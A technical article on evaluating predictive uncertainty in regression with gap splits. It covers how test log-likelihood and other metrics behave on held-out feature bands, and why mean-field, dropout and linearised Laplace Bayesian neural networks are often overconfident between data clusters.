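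Five of the seven hard shifts were edge hold-outs. Of the other two, one used test data from engines with a new type of fault, and the other used data from an air-quality sensor's first winter. A gap split has training rows on both sides of the band, which constrain the function more, so tuning may carry over somewhat better.

A tester who wants more direct evidence could hold out a narrow band inside one of the outer regions and use it for validation. This would test the settings in a real gap, though a smaller one. Applying the result to the main gap would still require assuming that the function behaves similarly in both places.

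### Testing the assumptions

Any finite interval width in an empty band depends on assumptions such as smoothness. One reply is that someone who plans to use a model between measured regions needs to know whether those assumptions work there, and the outputs in the held-out band provide evidence about this that no row outside the band can.

A gap split is a relevant test if the user will face gaps like the one it creates. For example, an engineer may have measured a machine at low and high temperatures and need predictions for the temperatures in between. Someone who chooses the next experiment by predictive variance also faces such gaps. If new data will come from the same distribution as the old, a standard split is more relevant.

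The user also has to choose the assumptions before looking at the held-out data in the band. Anyone who tries three length scales and keeps the one that scores best on the gap needs another gap to test that choice.

The cut feature must also matter for the prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* cuts only features that correlate strongly with the output, on the grounds that a model need not become more uncertain along a feature that is useless for prediction. If the output does not depend on the cut feature once the other features are known, a model can drop it, and the densities inside and outside the band overlap again as long as the other features cover the same range in both. If the cut feature is also unrelated to the other features, dropping it makes the rows exchangeable again, and the conformal guarantee holds.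 Narrow intervals in the band would then be correct.

Even when these conditions hold, one gap can only rule out widths that are badly wrong. Suppose the Gaussian process prediction at x = 0 is off by 0.3. That is 0.3, 0.5 or 1.7 standard deviations for length scales of 0.5, 1 and 2, so all three remain plausible. If the prediction is off by 1, the error is 1.0, 1.7 or 5.7 standard deviations, and the longest length scale looks very implausible. Adding noisy test rows at x = 0 would measure the error more precisely, but it would still be one error from one gap. A tester would need many gaps in functions of the same kind to find out whether 0.59 is a better width than 0.98.

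## How predictions inside the gap are scored

### The log density of one prediction

Most papers that use gap splits report the test log-likelihood on the held-out band. If the predictive distribution at a test point is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the true output is y, the point contributes

$$\log p(y\mid x)=-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\log s-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term is always about −0.92. The second rises as the prediction gets narrower, and the third is a penalty that grows with the square of the error, measured in predicted standard deviations.

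| Predicted std. deviation | Error | Log density (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −48.62 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.42 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.92 |

The score depends on both how accurate a prediction is and how well its uncertainty matches its error. The predictions that scored 0.88 and −1.42 were both off by exactly one of their own standard deviations, so their uncertainty matched their errors equally well, but the second error was ten times the first. For a given error, the score is highest when s equals the size of the error, so no Gaussian prediction that is off by 1 can score above −1.42.

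The penalty is also larger for a standard deviation that is too small than for one that is too large. Compared with the best s for the same error, a standard deviation ten times too large lowers the log density by 1.8 nats, and one ten times too small lowers it by 47. The log density can fall without limit. If the error grows to 10 while s stays at 0.1, it is about −5,000.

The scores also depend on the units of the output. Recording prices in thousands of euros instead of euros adds log(1000), or 6.9 nats, to every log density. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* standardises the outputs for training but reports scores in the original units, which means subtracting the log of the standard deviation used for scaling from each log density. The difference between two methods' scores on the same dataset is the same in any units, but comparing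 raw scores between datasets, such as naval and concrete, is meaningless. Some papers, including *ELBOing Stein*, report the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

A Bayesian neural network predicts with many networks, and the software has to average their densities before taking the log. Suppose two equally weighted networks have a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and one predicts the output exactly while the other is off by 1. Averaging the densities first gives a log density of 0.69, whereas taking the logs first gives −23.6. The order matters most in a gap, where the networks tend to disagree.

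### Averages over rows and splits

Because the log density has no lower bound, a few rows can determine the average. If 99 rows score 0.88 and one scores −48.6, the average is 0.39. If that one row scores −5,000 instead, the average falls to −49.

A single bad split can also dominate an average over splits. Linearised Laplace averaged −15.66 on the 16 naval gap splits. All 16 could have scored around −16, or 15 could have scored 3 and one near −296. The first pattern would suggest a general problem, and the second a problem with one feature.

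Reporting the score of each split separately helps show where a bad result comes from. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* does this for two splits of the concrete dataset. Mean-field variational inference scored −3.30 in the cement gap and −27.14 in the superplasticiser gap. But in the superplasticiser split, its root mean squared error was already 24 outside the gap, where most other methods had about 5. The bad score in the gap therefore came at least partly from a network that had failed to fit its training data.

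Error bars on the average need care too. The usual standard error divides the standard deviation of the D split scores by √D, which assumes that the splits are independent, but gap splits share many of their rows. If any two split scores have a correlation of ρ, the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(D-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With wine's 11 splits and a correlation of 1/3, this is about 2.5. The true correlation is hard to know because each dataset gives only one set of splits. The features are also not a random sample from a larger set, so the spread between their scores partly reflects that some cuts are harder than others.

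Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, instead compute the standard error over test rows, as the standard deviation of the log densities divided by the square root of the number of rows. This assumes that the rows are independent draws from the distribution of interest. For a single gap split, it accounts for chance variation in which rows fell in the band, but not for the network's random initialization or the choice of cut. It can also be far too small if disastrous predictions are rare and the test set contains none.

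When two methods are tested on the same splits, it helps to compare their scores split by split. Suppose method A scores −1.0, −2.0, −3.5 and −5.5 on four splits and method B scores −1.2, −2.3, −3.7 and −5.8. Their averages are −3.00 and −3.25, each with a standard error of about 1, so the methods look indistinguishable, but A is ahead by 0.2 or 0.3 on every split. Taking the difference on each split removes the variation in difficulty that affects both methods. The standard error of the average difference is still too small, though, because the splits overlap.

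A median over rows shows how the method does on a typical row. It should be reported alongside the mean, not instead of it, because a gap test is meant to find severe failures and the median can hide them. Ranks can hide them too. Antorán and colleagues rank five methods on each dataset and average the ranks. This stops one dataset from dominating the result, but losing by 0.01 nats counts as much as losing by 1,000.

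### A worse posterior with a better score

A method can score well in a gap even if it approximates its posterior poorly. Yao, Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019), using data from the curve 0.1x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They drew 80 training and 20 validation inputs from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4. The 200 test inputs covered the whole range from −4 to 4, so about a quarter of them fell in the gap.

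One study compared ten methods with a 50,000-iteration run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). All used a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and were given the true noise level. One was probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. HMC's predictive distribution widened in the gap, while PBP's stayed much narrower. PBP nevertheless had a higher test log-likelihood than HMC (−0.25 against −0.42).

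Between −1 and 1, the true curve only rises from −0.1 to 0.1, so a nearly flat line through the gap is almost exactly right. The prior allowed much more variation, and there were no data in the gap to rule it out, so HMC kept the uncertainty. PBP lost it because its approximation was poor, and its narrow predictions happened to be accurate here.

A second task used a wavier curve, −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), which varies about as much as a typical function drawn from the prior. Here the sparse region ran from −2 to 2 and contained two training points. The table shows results on both tasks for HMC and four of the ten methods. SGHMC is a version of HMC that uses small batches of data.

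| | Flat gap: RMSE | Log-likelihood | Coverage | Width | Wavy curve: RMSE | Log-likelihood | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.18 | −0.42 | 100% | 3.09 | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| PBP | 0.12 | −0.25 | 100% | 2.01 | 2.92 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.26 | −0.45 | 100% | 3.24 | 2.33 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Ensemble | 0.14 | −0.27 | 100% | 2.12 | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
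| SGHMC | 0.22 | −0.53 | 100% | 3.71 | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |

PBP had the best log-likelihood on the first task and the worst on the second. The score can therefore expose a bad approximation, but whether it does depends on what the true function does in the gap. Even on the wavy curve, SGHMC scored slightly higher than HMC, with wider intervals and less accurate means than HMC's.

On the first task, PBP's mean predictions were somewhat more accurate than HMC's, although Yao and colleagues describe them as identical. By the Gaussian formula, the difference in accuracy accounts for at most about 0.04 of the 0.17 nats between the two methods, and the rest comes from PBP's narrower intervals. The test outputs also seem to have been noise-free, since the errors are far smaller than noise would make them. This would explain the 100% coverage, because allowing for noise alone makes a 95%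 interval almost 2 wide, while the errors are only 0.1 to 0.3.

In the workshop version of the paper, Yao and colleagues print a formula that averages the log densities of the individual networks. With intervals as wide as HMC's, that formula would give about −1.0 at best, so they probably averaged the densities before taking the log, which is the correct method.

### Two separate questions

Deshpande and colleagues explain why this can happen. Test log-likelihood estimates how close the predictive distribution is to the distribution that generated the data, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

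$$\text{test log-likelihood}\approx-\mathrm{KL}(\text{true distribution}\,\|\,\text{predictive distribution})+\text{constant}$$

The exact posterior doesn't appear in this formula. With limited data, its predictions can be far from the truth even if the model is correct, and a worse approximation to it may then be closer to the truth by accident.

In one of their examples, they fitted a correctly specified straight line to ten training points, then took a good approximation to the posterior and inflated its variance by different amounts. Two of the inflated versions scored clearly higher than the exact posterior on 10,000 test points, and the score dropped only with further inflation. These versions scored higher because they were too wide, whereas the wrong posterior in Yao's cubic example scored higher because it was too narrow.

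The mistake can change a conclusion. In another example, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a linear model that assumed constant noise to 100 points whose noise varied. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07 under the exact posterior, but −0.29 to 1.99 under the approximation with the best test log-likelihood. An analyst who chose that approximation would no longer conclude that the slope differs from zero.

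The tester therefore has to decide whether to measure how well a method approximates its posterior or how useful its predictions are. Measuring the approximation requires a trusted reference for the same model and prior, such as a long HMC run, which the tester can compare with the method at any input without knowing the true outputs. Measuring usefulness does require true outputs. Deshpande and colleagues consider test log-likelihood a reasonable choice for this, partly because it is a strictly proper score, meaning that only the true distribution gets the highest score on average.

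Researchers have disagreed about what a gap score means. Ober and Rasmussen treated the log-likelihood on gap splits as a test of whether a model can represent in-between uncertainty. The UNA paper objects that a model can score well without representing it, and shows two neural linear models with nearly equal test log-likelihoods, only one of which becomes more uncertain in the gap. The objection seems right for good scores, but a terrible score is stronger evidence about a model's uncertainty, because it occurs only when errors are many times larger than the predicted standard deviation.

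### Other measures

Several other measures each answer a narrower question.

| Measure | What it shows | Needs true outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | How far off the mean predictions are | Yes |
| Interval coverage | How often the intervals contain the output | Yes |
| Interval width | How precise the predictions are | No |
| Regression calibration error | Whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies | Yes |
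| Uncertainty in the band relative to outside | Whether uncertainty rises in the gap | No |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | Whether larger uncertainty goes with larger errors | Yes |
| Detection of badly predicted points | Whether uncertainty flags bad predictions in the band | Yes |

RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. It ignores the predicted uncertainty, so it can show whether a low log-likelihood comes from bad means. The two scores can also rank models differently. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to a sine wave. One followed the wave, with an RMSE of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise level far too high. The other missed the wave almost entirely, with an RMSE of 0.737, and still had the higher log-likelihood.

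Coverage should be reported with interval width, because a wide enough interval will always contain the true value. Coverage counts a near miss the same as a miss by 100 standard deviations, so it is more stable than log-likelihood but doesn't measure how large the misses are.

Regression calibration error extends the idea of coverage to many probability levels. If the model says there is a 30% chance that the output is below some value, this should happen for about 30% of test points. A simple version takes K levels and averages the differences:

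$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|p_k-\hat p_k\right|$$

Here p_k is the predicted probability and p̂_k the observed share. The tester should compute this score for the gap alone, because excessive caution outside the gap can cancel overconfidence inside it. Antorán and colleagues use a variant that covers only the tails. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. In their test on a flight-delay dataset with two million training rows, MFVI had the best tail calibration of five methods but the worst RMSE.

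The UNA paper measures the relative change in average epistemic uncertainty from outside the gap to inside it, so 100% means that the uncertainty doubles. This is the most direct check for in-between uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether the increase is large enough, since going from 0.01 to 0.02 is also 100%. A larger increase isn't always better. When the concrete dataset was split along superplasticiser, uncertainty rose by 416% with LUNA, the paper's own method, and by 119% with a Gaussian process, but the Gaussian process had the higher log-likelihood in the gap (−3.40 against −4.28). On one split of the boston dataset, even the Gaussian process was less uncertain inside the gap than outside it.

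Correlations between predicted standard deviation and absolute error look low even for ideal models, because errors are partly random. If half the points have a true standard deviation of 1 and the other half 2, and the model predicts each one correctly, the correlation is still only 0.39. Diaz-Bone and colleagues try to reduce the effect of noise by measuring errors against a network trained on the full dataset, including the held-out band. As they acknowledge, that network only approximates the true function.

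Another score measures how well a model's uncertainty detects badly predicted rows in the gap. A row in the gap counts as badly predicted if its error exceeds the 90th percentile of errors on reserved outer rows. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad row has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen outer row. Guessing gives 0.5. The score excludes rows in the gap that the model predicts well, so the model isn't penalized for being uncertain about them.

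AUROC and correlation favoured different methods. Across eight UCI datasets, an ensemble whose members included random functions with a short length scale had an average AUROC of 0.844 and a correlation of 0.176. An ordinary ensemble trained on resampled data had a lower AUROC (0.734) but a higher correlation (0.304). Neither measure depends on the scale of the predicted standard deviations, so dividing them all by 100 would leave both unchanged but make the log-likelihood much worse.

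### Synthetic tasks with a known reference

Real tables have only one output per row, so they don't show how uncertain a model should have been, but synthetic data can. Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew functions from a Gaussian process, placed the training points in three tight clusters and used the exact posterior as a reference. Against the true function, the ensemble with random functions had a correlation of 0.596 and the ordinary ensemble had 0.410, whereas their order was reversed on the UCI tables. The random functions may have helped because they had the same type of kernel as the process that generated the data.

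*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic inputs. It keeps the input columns of 13 real tables and replaces the outputs by drawing a function from a known prior, evaluating it on the real rows and adding noise of a known kind. Updating the same prior on the training rows gives a reference posterior that is correct for the way the data were generated. Combining the 13 tables with three types of prior (Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and small Bayesian neural networks), four noise models and two patterns of data coverage gives 312 tasks, each run with ten random seeds.

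Their target is the expected loss of the model's prediction over all functions that remain plausible under the reference posterior. For squared error, the epistemic part is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[f(x)]+\bigl(m_{\text{ref}}(x)-\hat y(x)\bigr)^2$$

where m_ref is the mean of the reference posterior and ŷ the model's prediction. In the earlier Gaussian process example with a length scale of 1, the variance in the middle of the gap is 0.35. A model whose prediction there is 0.5 away from the posterior mean should therefore report an epistemic variance of 0.60. This holds even if its prediction happens to match the true function, so a lucky guess like PBP's doesn't count as knowledge.

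Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods by the rank correlation between each method's epistemic uncertainty and this target. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method tracked the variance term better than the full target, so the methods mostly missed the part of the target that comes from bias in their own predictions.

They also checked whether detecting unfamiliar data could replace the reference. Methods trained on white wines had to pick out red wines by their epistemic uncertainty. The ranking of methods agreed closely with the main one, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 means no association. But red wines lie far from white wines in the input space. When the comparison was limited to red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64.

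A tester could apply a gap split to one of these tables and compare each model's standard deviations in the band with the reference, row by row. It would be important to compare their sizes as well as their ranks, because a rank correlation can be perfect even if every standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be. The reference also depends on the prior that generated the outputs. Methods did somewhat better in the benchmark when that prior resembled their own, and real concrete strength or wine quality may not behave like a draw from any of the three priors.

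## Why some neural networks stay confident inside a gap

A Bayesian neural network can be overconfident in a gap because its exact posterior is too narrow there, or because the method approximates the posterior badly. To find out which, Foong and colleagues started with a one-dimensional problem small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to provide a reference posterior.

### The sine experiment

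They took inputs in two separate clusters and set the outputs to a sine wave plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With every method, they fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, whose response is a smooth S-shaped curve, and used the true noise level. The error bars in the comparison and all the standard deviations below leave out the noise, so they show only how uncertain the network is about the underlying sine wave.

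With one input feature, the network has 151 weights and biases. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) treats them as independent, while full-covariance variational inference (FCVI) fits a correlation for each of the 11,325 pairs. Linearised Laplace also includes these correlations, but computes them from the curvature of the posterior around the MAP weights. For HMC, Foong and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 iterations and took samples from the next 20,000.

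Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and linearised Laplace gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones in the gap. Full-covariance variational inference also gave wider error bars in the gap, though they were slightly too wide at the data. With mean-field variational inference, the error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data. The HMC result shows that this kind of network can represent in-between uncertainty, so the mean-field approximation must have lost it.

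### Independent output weights

The loss is easiest to explain for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network with one hidden layer of them computes

$$f(x)=\sum_i W_i\,\phi(u_i x+v_i)+b,\qquad \phi(a)=\max(0,a)$$

Suppose the input weights u and biases v are fixed numbers, and only the output weights W and the output bias b are uncertain. If these are independent, their contributions to the variance simply add up:

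$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[W_i]\,\phi(u_i x+v_i)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared activation is zero on one side of the unit's kink (the input where the unit switches on) and a rising parabola on the other. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. A sum of convex functions with positive multipliers is also convex, so the total variance is convex. At any input between two others, the variance is at most the larger of the variances at those two inputs. If the variance is low in both clusters, it must therefore also be low in the gap, however the network is trained.

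Correlated output weights don't have this limit. Take three units with kinks at −2, 0 and 2, and combine them in the proportions 1, −2 and 1:

$$t(x)=\phi(x+2)-2\phi(x)+\phi(x-2)$$

This function is shaped like a tent. It is zero up to x = −2, rises to 2 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 2, and stays there. In this example, the three output weights have standard deviations of 2, 4 and 2.

| Output weights | Std. deviation at x = −3 | At x = 0 | At x = 3 |
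|---|---|---|---|
| Vary together in the proportions 1, −2, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 15.7 |

When the weights vary together, only the height of the tent changes, so the curve stays the same in both clusters. When they vary independently, their effects no longer cancel at x = 3. Even if the second and third weights were fixed, the standard deviation there would still be 10. Shrinking the first weight's variance would lower it, but would also lower the uncertainty in the gap.

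Foong and colleagues checked the role of the output weights with three ReLU networks on the sine data. The first used a mean-field approximation for all its weights. The second had fixed input weights and used the approximation only for its output weights. Both had convex variance. The third also had fixed input weights, but it used exact Bayesian linear regression, which gave its output weights a full covariance, and its uncertainty rose in the gap.

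The proof requires the square of the activation function to be convex. This is not true of tanh, which levels off, so the proof does not cover the original sine experiment, even though MFVI failed there in the same way. It also does not cover radial basis units, which respond only to inputs near a particular point. Foong and colleagues mention an earlier plot in which a mean-field network with such units seemed to show in-between uncertainty.

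### Moving a kink

Uncertain input weights could help, because they let the kinks move. Foong and colleagues explain why independence still causes trouble with a network of two ReLU units and data at only two inputs. The following numbers are a simple case of their argument. Suppose the data lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 6), and the network is

$$f(x)=\phi(x+v_1)+\phi(x+v_2)$$

With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, the kinks are at −1 and 1. The network fits both points, since f(−3) = 0 and f(3) = 4 + 2 = 6. But other positions inside the gap would fit just as well, so a good posterior should be uncertain about where the kinks are.

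Changing v₂ from −1 to 0 moves the second kink to x = 0, but it also raises f(3) to 7. Lowering v₁ from 1 to 0 at the same time brings f(3) back to 6. The network still fits the data as long as v₁ + v₂ = 0 and both kinks stay between the data points. The output at x = 0 is then |v₁|, so it changes as the kinks move.

Suppose each bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. If v₂ always equals −v₁, the output's standard deviation is about 0.5 at x = 0 and zero at both data points. If the biases are independent, it is still about 0.5 at x = 0 but 0.71 at x = 3, one of the data points.

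A mean-field approximation can therefore either fit the data badly or shrink the variances of the weights. Shrinking the variances also worsens the training objective, which penalises distributions that differ from the prior. According to Foong and colleagues, MFVI in practice switches off some hidden units, which lets it fit the data while shrinking as few variances as possible.

### Bounds for one hidden layer

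Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit that holds even when the input weights are uncertain. Their first theorem assumes a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. For an input r on the straight line between p and q, it states that

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

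if one of two conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- p and q differ in only one feature, which is negative for one and positive for the other, and r has a value of that feature closer to zero than either.

This is slightly weaker than convexity. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most 0.14 at r.

The second condition describes an idealised gap split. Testers usually shift each feature to a mean of zero, so the held-out band of a roughly symmetric feature contains zero and has training data on both sides. If a feature is very skewed, the whole band may lie on one side of zero, where the theorem may not apply. Real rows also rarely differ in just one feature. But the problem seems to extend beyond the lines in the theorem. When Foong, Burt and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in a five-dimensional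 input space, mean-field networks were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

The proof splits the variance into a part from the output weights and a part from the input weights. The first part is convex, as before. The second may not be convex, but along the line, each unit's contribution grows with distance from zero on one side and is at least as large there as at the mirror-image point on the other side. These two facts give the bound.

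A second theorem covers Monte Carlo dropout with the same architecture, if dropout acts on the hidden units but not the inputs. The input weights are then fixed and the hidden units switch off independently, so the variance is convex along every line.

Dropping inputs as well removes the convexity, but the variance at the origin still can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds it. Another limit applies to networks of any depth. With a single input feature and a dropout rate of 5%, the input is dropped on one pass in twenty, and on those passes the network gives the same output everywhere. Foong, Burt and colleagues prove that in this case the mean predictions at two inputs can differ by at most 12.6 times the larger of the two standard deviations. In the cubic problem, the true values at x = −3 and x = 3 are −27 and 27, so a dropout network that gets both means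 right must have a standard deviation of at least 4.3 at one of those inputs, however much data it was trained on.

Exact Bayesian linear regression also produces a convex variance, so a convex variance is a mistake only if the exact posterior behaves differently. Foong, Burt and colleagues therefore compared MFVI and dropout with two references on a dataset with two input features and two clusters. The references were 250,000 HMC samples and a Gaussian process (GP) equivalent to an infinitely wide network. They were almost indistinguishable, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. MFVI and dropout were each about as confident between the clusters as at them.

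### Deeper networks

With two hidden layers, independence no longer forces low variance in the gap. A third theorem shows that a wide enough mean-field network can match any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. The same is true of dropout if no inputs are dropped.

The construction for mean-field networks needs only two units in the second hidden layer, one to produce the mean and one to produce the desired standard deviation. The output weight on the second unit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while all the other weights are almost fixed. For example, to get a standard deviation of 4 at x = 0 and 0 in the clusters, the second unit can compute 2t(x), twice the tent from earlier. Its random output weight then scales the whole tent, and flips it when negative. This works even though the weights are independent, because the earlier layers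 have already combined the kinks in the right proportions.

The theorem only covers the mean and variance at each input separately, not how the outputs at different inputs vary together. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find such weights. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. They divided the GP's standard deviation by the network's at 300 points on the line through the two clusters, so a ratio of 1 would be a perfect match. Between the clusters, MFVI and dropout often had ratios around 10, so they were about ten times too confident. At the clusters they were somewhat too uncertain. Adding layers did not help.

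Some networks may stay confident in the gap because the optimiser starts in a bad place. To test this, researchers first trained networks with two hidden layers to copy the GP's mean and variance, including the wide error bars in the gap. They then shifted gradually to the usual training objectives and continued for another 100,000 steps. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared again, so the objectives seem to be at least partly responsible.

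This does not settle how much the mean-field assumption harms large networks. Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued in a 2020 paper, which Foong, Burt and colleagues discuss, that the assumption becomes less restrictive in deeper networks. Their evidence comes from image classification benchmarks and comparisons between distributions over weights. A network could do well on both and still be overconfident between two clusters in a small regression problem.

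The overconfidence can cause problems in practice. In an active learning test on the naval dataset, each model started with five labelled rows and added 50 more, always choosing the row with the highest predictive variance. The outputs were normalised, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

| Model | Chosen by variance | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| GP, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
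| MFVI, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| GP, four hidden layers | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| MFVI, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The rows form clusters at different distances from the origin. The mean-field network with one hidden layer chose no rows from the clusters closest to the origin and too many from some of the distant ones, as the first theorem suggests. With four layers, choosing by variance was no longer harmful, but it was barely better than choosing at random.

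### How linearised Laplace widens in the gap

Linearised Laplace expands the network around the MAP weights using g(x), the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights. Each entry gives how much the output changes when one weight changes slightly. The variance of the prediction is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=g(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,g(x),\qquad \Sigma=\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n g(x_n)g(x_n)^{\mathsf T}+P\Bigr)^{-1}$$

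Here σ² is the noise variance, the sum runs over the training points, and P is a diagonal matrix containing one over the prior variance of each weight. If changing the weights together in some direction would alter the prediction at a training point, the sum is large in that direction and the variance is small. If the change would alter none of the training predictions, the variance stays as large as the prior allows. An input in the gap has a wide error bar if a change of this second kind would alter its prediction.

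The network with two kinks shows how this works. Treat only v₁ and v₂ as uncertain, with prior variances of 1, and suppose there is one observation at each data point with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Each entry of the gradient is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so g is (0, 0) at x = −3, (1, 0) at x = 0 and (1, 1) at x = 3. This gives

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.50&-0.50\\-0.50&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

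The correlation between the two biases is about −0.99. The observation at x = 3 fixes their sum but barely constrains their difference, so the kinks can move in opposite directions. The table compares this Gaussian with two in which the biases are independent.

| Distribution of v₁ and v₂ | Std. deviation at x = −3 | At x = 0 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Same variances, no correlation | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
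| Best mean-field fit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Dropping the correlation ruins the fit at x = 3. The best mean-field fit avoids this by giving each bias a standard deviation of only 0.10, which removes most of the uncertainty in the gap.

The mean-field fit is also too uncertain at x = 3, where its standard deviation is 0.14 instead of 0.10. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that in Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance for all weights, MFVI's predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact one. They also prove that the ratio of MFVI's variance to the exact variance averages exactly 1 across the principal directions of the exact posterior. In the example, the ratio is 1.99 along the direction that the data constrain and 0.01 along the other. MFVI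 is therefore too confident in some places and not confident enough in others, so the common description of it as overconfident is incomplete.

Multiplying all of MFVI's variances by a constant can't correct both errors. In the example, matching the standard deviation of 0.71 in the gap takes a factor of about 51, which would raise the standard deviation at x = 3 to 1.00. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in regression models with 500 fixed basis functions on UCI datasets. To match the exact predictions, they had to shrink the variances for ordinary test rows and often had to enlarge them for rows outside the training distribution. Their theorems cover only linear models, but they also trained two mean-field neural networks on a sine curve. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals at the data than the one with 16.

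Linearised Laplace works poorly with ReLU units because the gradient jumps at each kink. In the two-unit network, the second unit switches on at x = 1. The standard deviation suddenly drops there from 0.71 to 0.10, although the gap continues to x = 3. Foong and colleagues saw similar jumps in their plots, so they used only tanh units for this method on the UCI datasets.

Full covariance matrices are impractical for large networks, and some recent methods restore only some of the correlations. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts distributions on their entries, so weights that share an entry are correlated. A 50-by-50 layer of rank 5 needs distributions for 500 entries instead of 2,500 weights. Restoring some correlations does not guarantee high uncertainty inside a gap, though, because which correlations are needed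 depends on where the gap is.

### Neural linear models and their features

Linearised Laplace amounts to Bayesian linear regression with one feature per weight, namely that weight's entry in the gradient. A neural linear model keeps only the features that belong to the output weights, which are the activations φ(x) of the last hidden layer. It treats all earlier weights as known. Its variance is

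$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}V\phi(x),\qquad V=\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^{\mathsf T}+\frac{1}{\alpha}I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

where α is the prior variance of each output weight.

The matrix V includes all correlations between the output weights, so the convexity argument for independent weights doesn't apply. The third ReLU network in the sine experiment was this kind of model, and its uncertainty rose in the gap. But the earlier layers are fixed, so the kinks can't move, and the model's uncertainty in the gap depends on their positions after training.

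Suppose the gap runs from −2 to 2 and no ReLU feature bends inside it. Every feature is then a straight line across the gap, so φ(0) is halfway between φ(−2) and φ(2). The standard deviation at x = 0 is therefore at most the average of those at the two edges, for any V. These features can't form the tent, which needs a kink at x = 0, because any combination of them that is zero at both edges is also zero everywhere between them.

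Ordinary training gives the network no reason to put kinks in the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* examines three ways of training the features:

- MAP training penalises large weights. Features that vary in the gap tend to need larger weights and do not improve the fit, so the penalty discourages them.
- Maximum likelihood training has no such penalty, but it does not reward variation in the gap either. The result depends on the random starting weights, and few runs produced useful features.
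- Marginal likelihood training averages over the output weights while it learns the features. It had the same problem as MAP when the weight penalty was strong and the same problem as maximum likelihood when it was weak.

Having more features helps because it is then more likely that some will bend in the gap by chance. Small networks consistently failed, even when trained without a penalty.

Choosing the penalty on validation data does not solve the problem. In the UNA comparison of two models with nearly equal test log-likelihoods, the model with a strong penalty had narrow error bars in the gap, while the model with no penalty had wider ones. *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives their scores as −2.581 and −2.587 respectively, so choosing the higher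 score would select the overconfident model.

This failure can be avoided. Ober and Rasmussen also trained features by marginal likelihood, and their models that treated the noise variance as uncertain did not get catastrophic scores on the gap splits.

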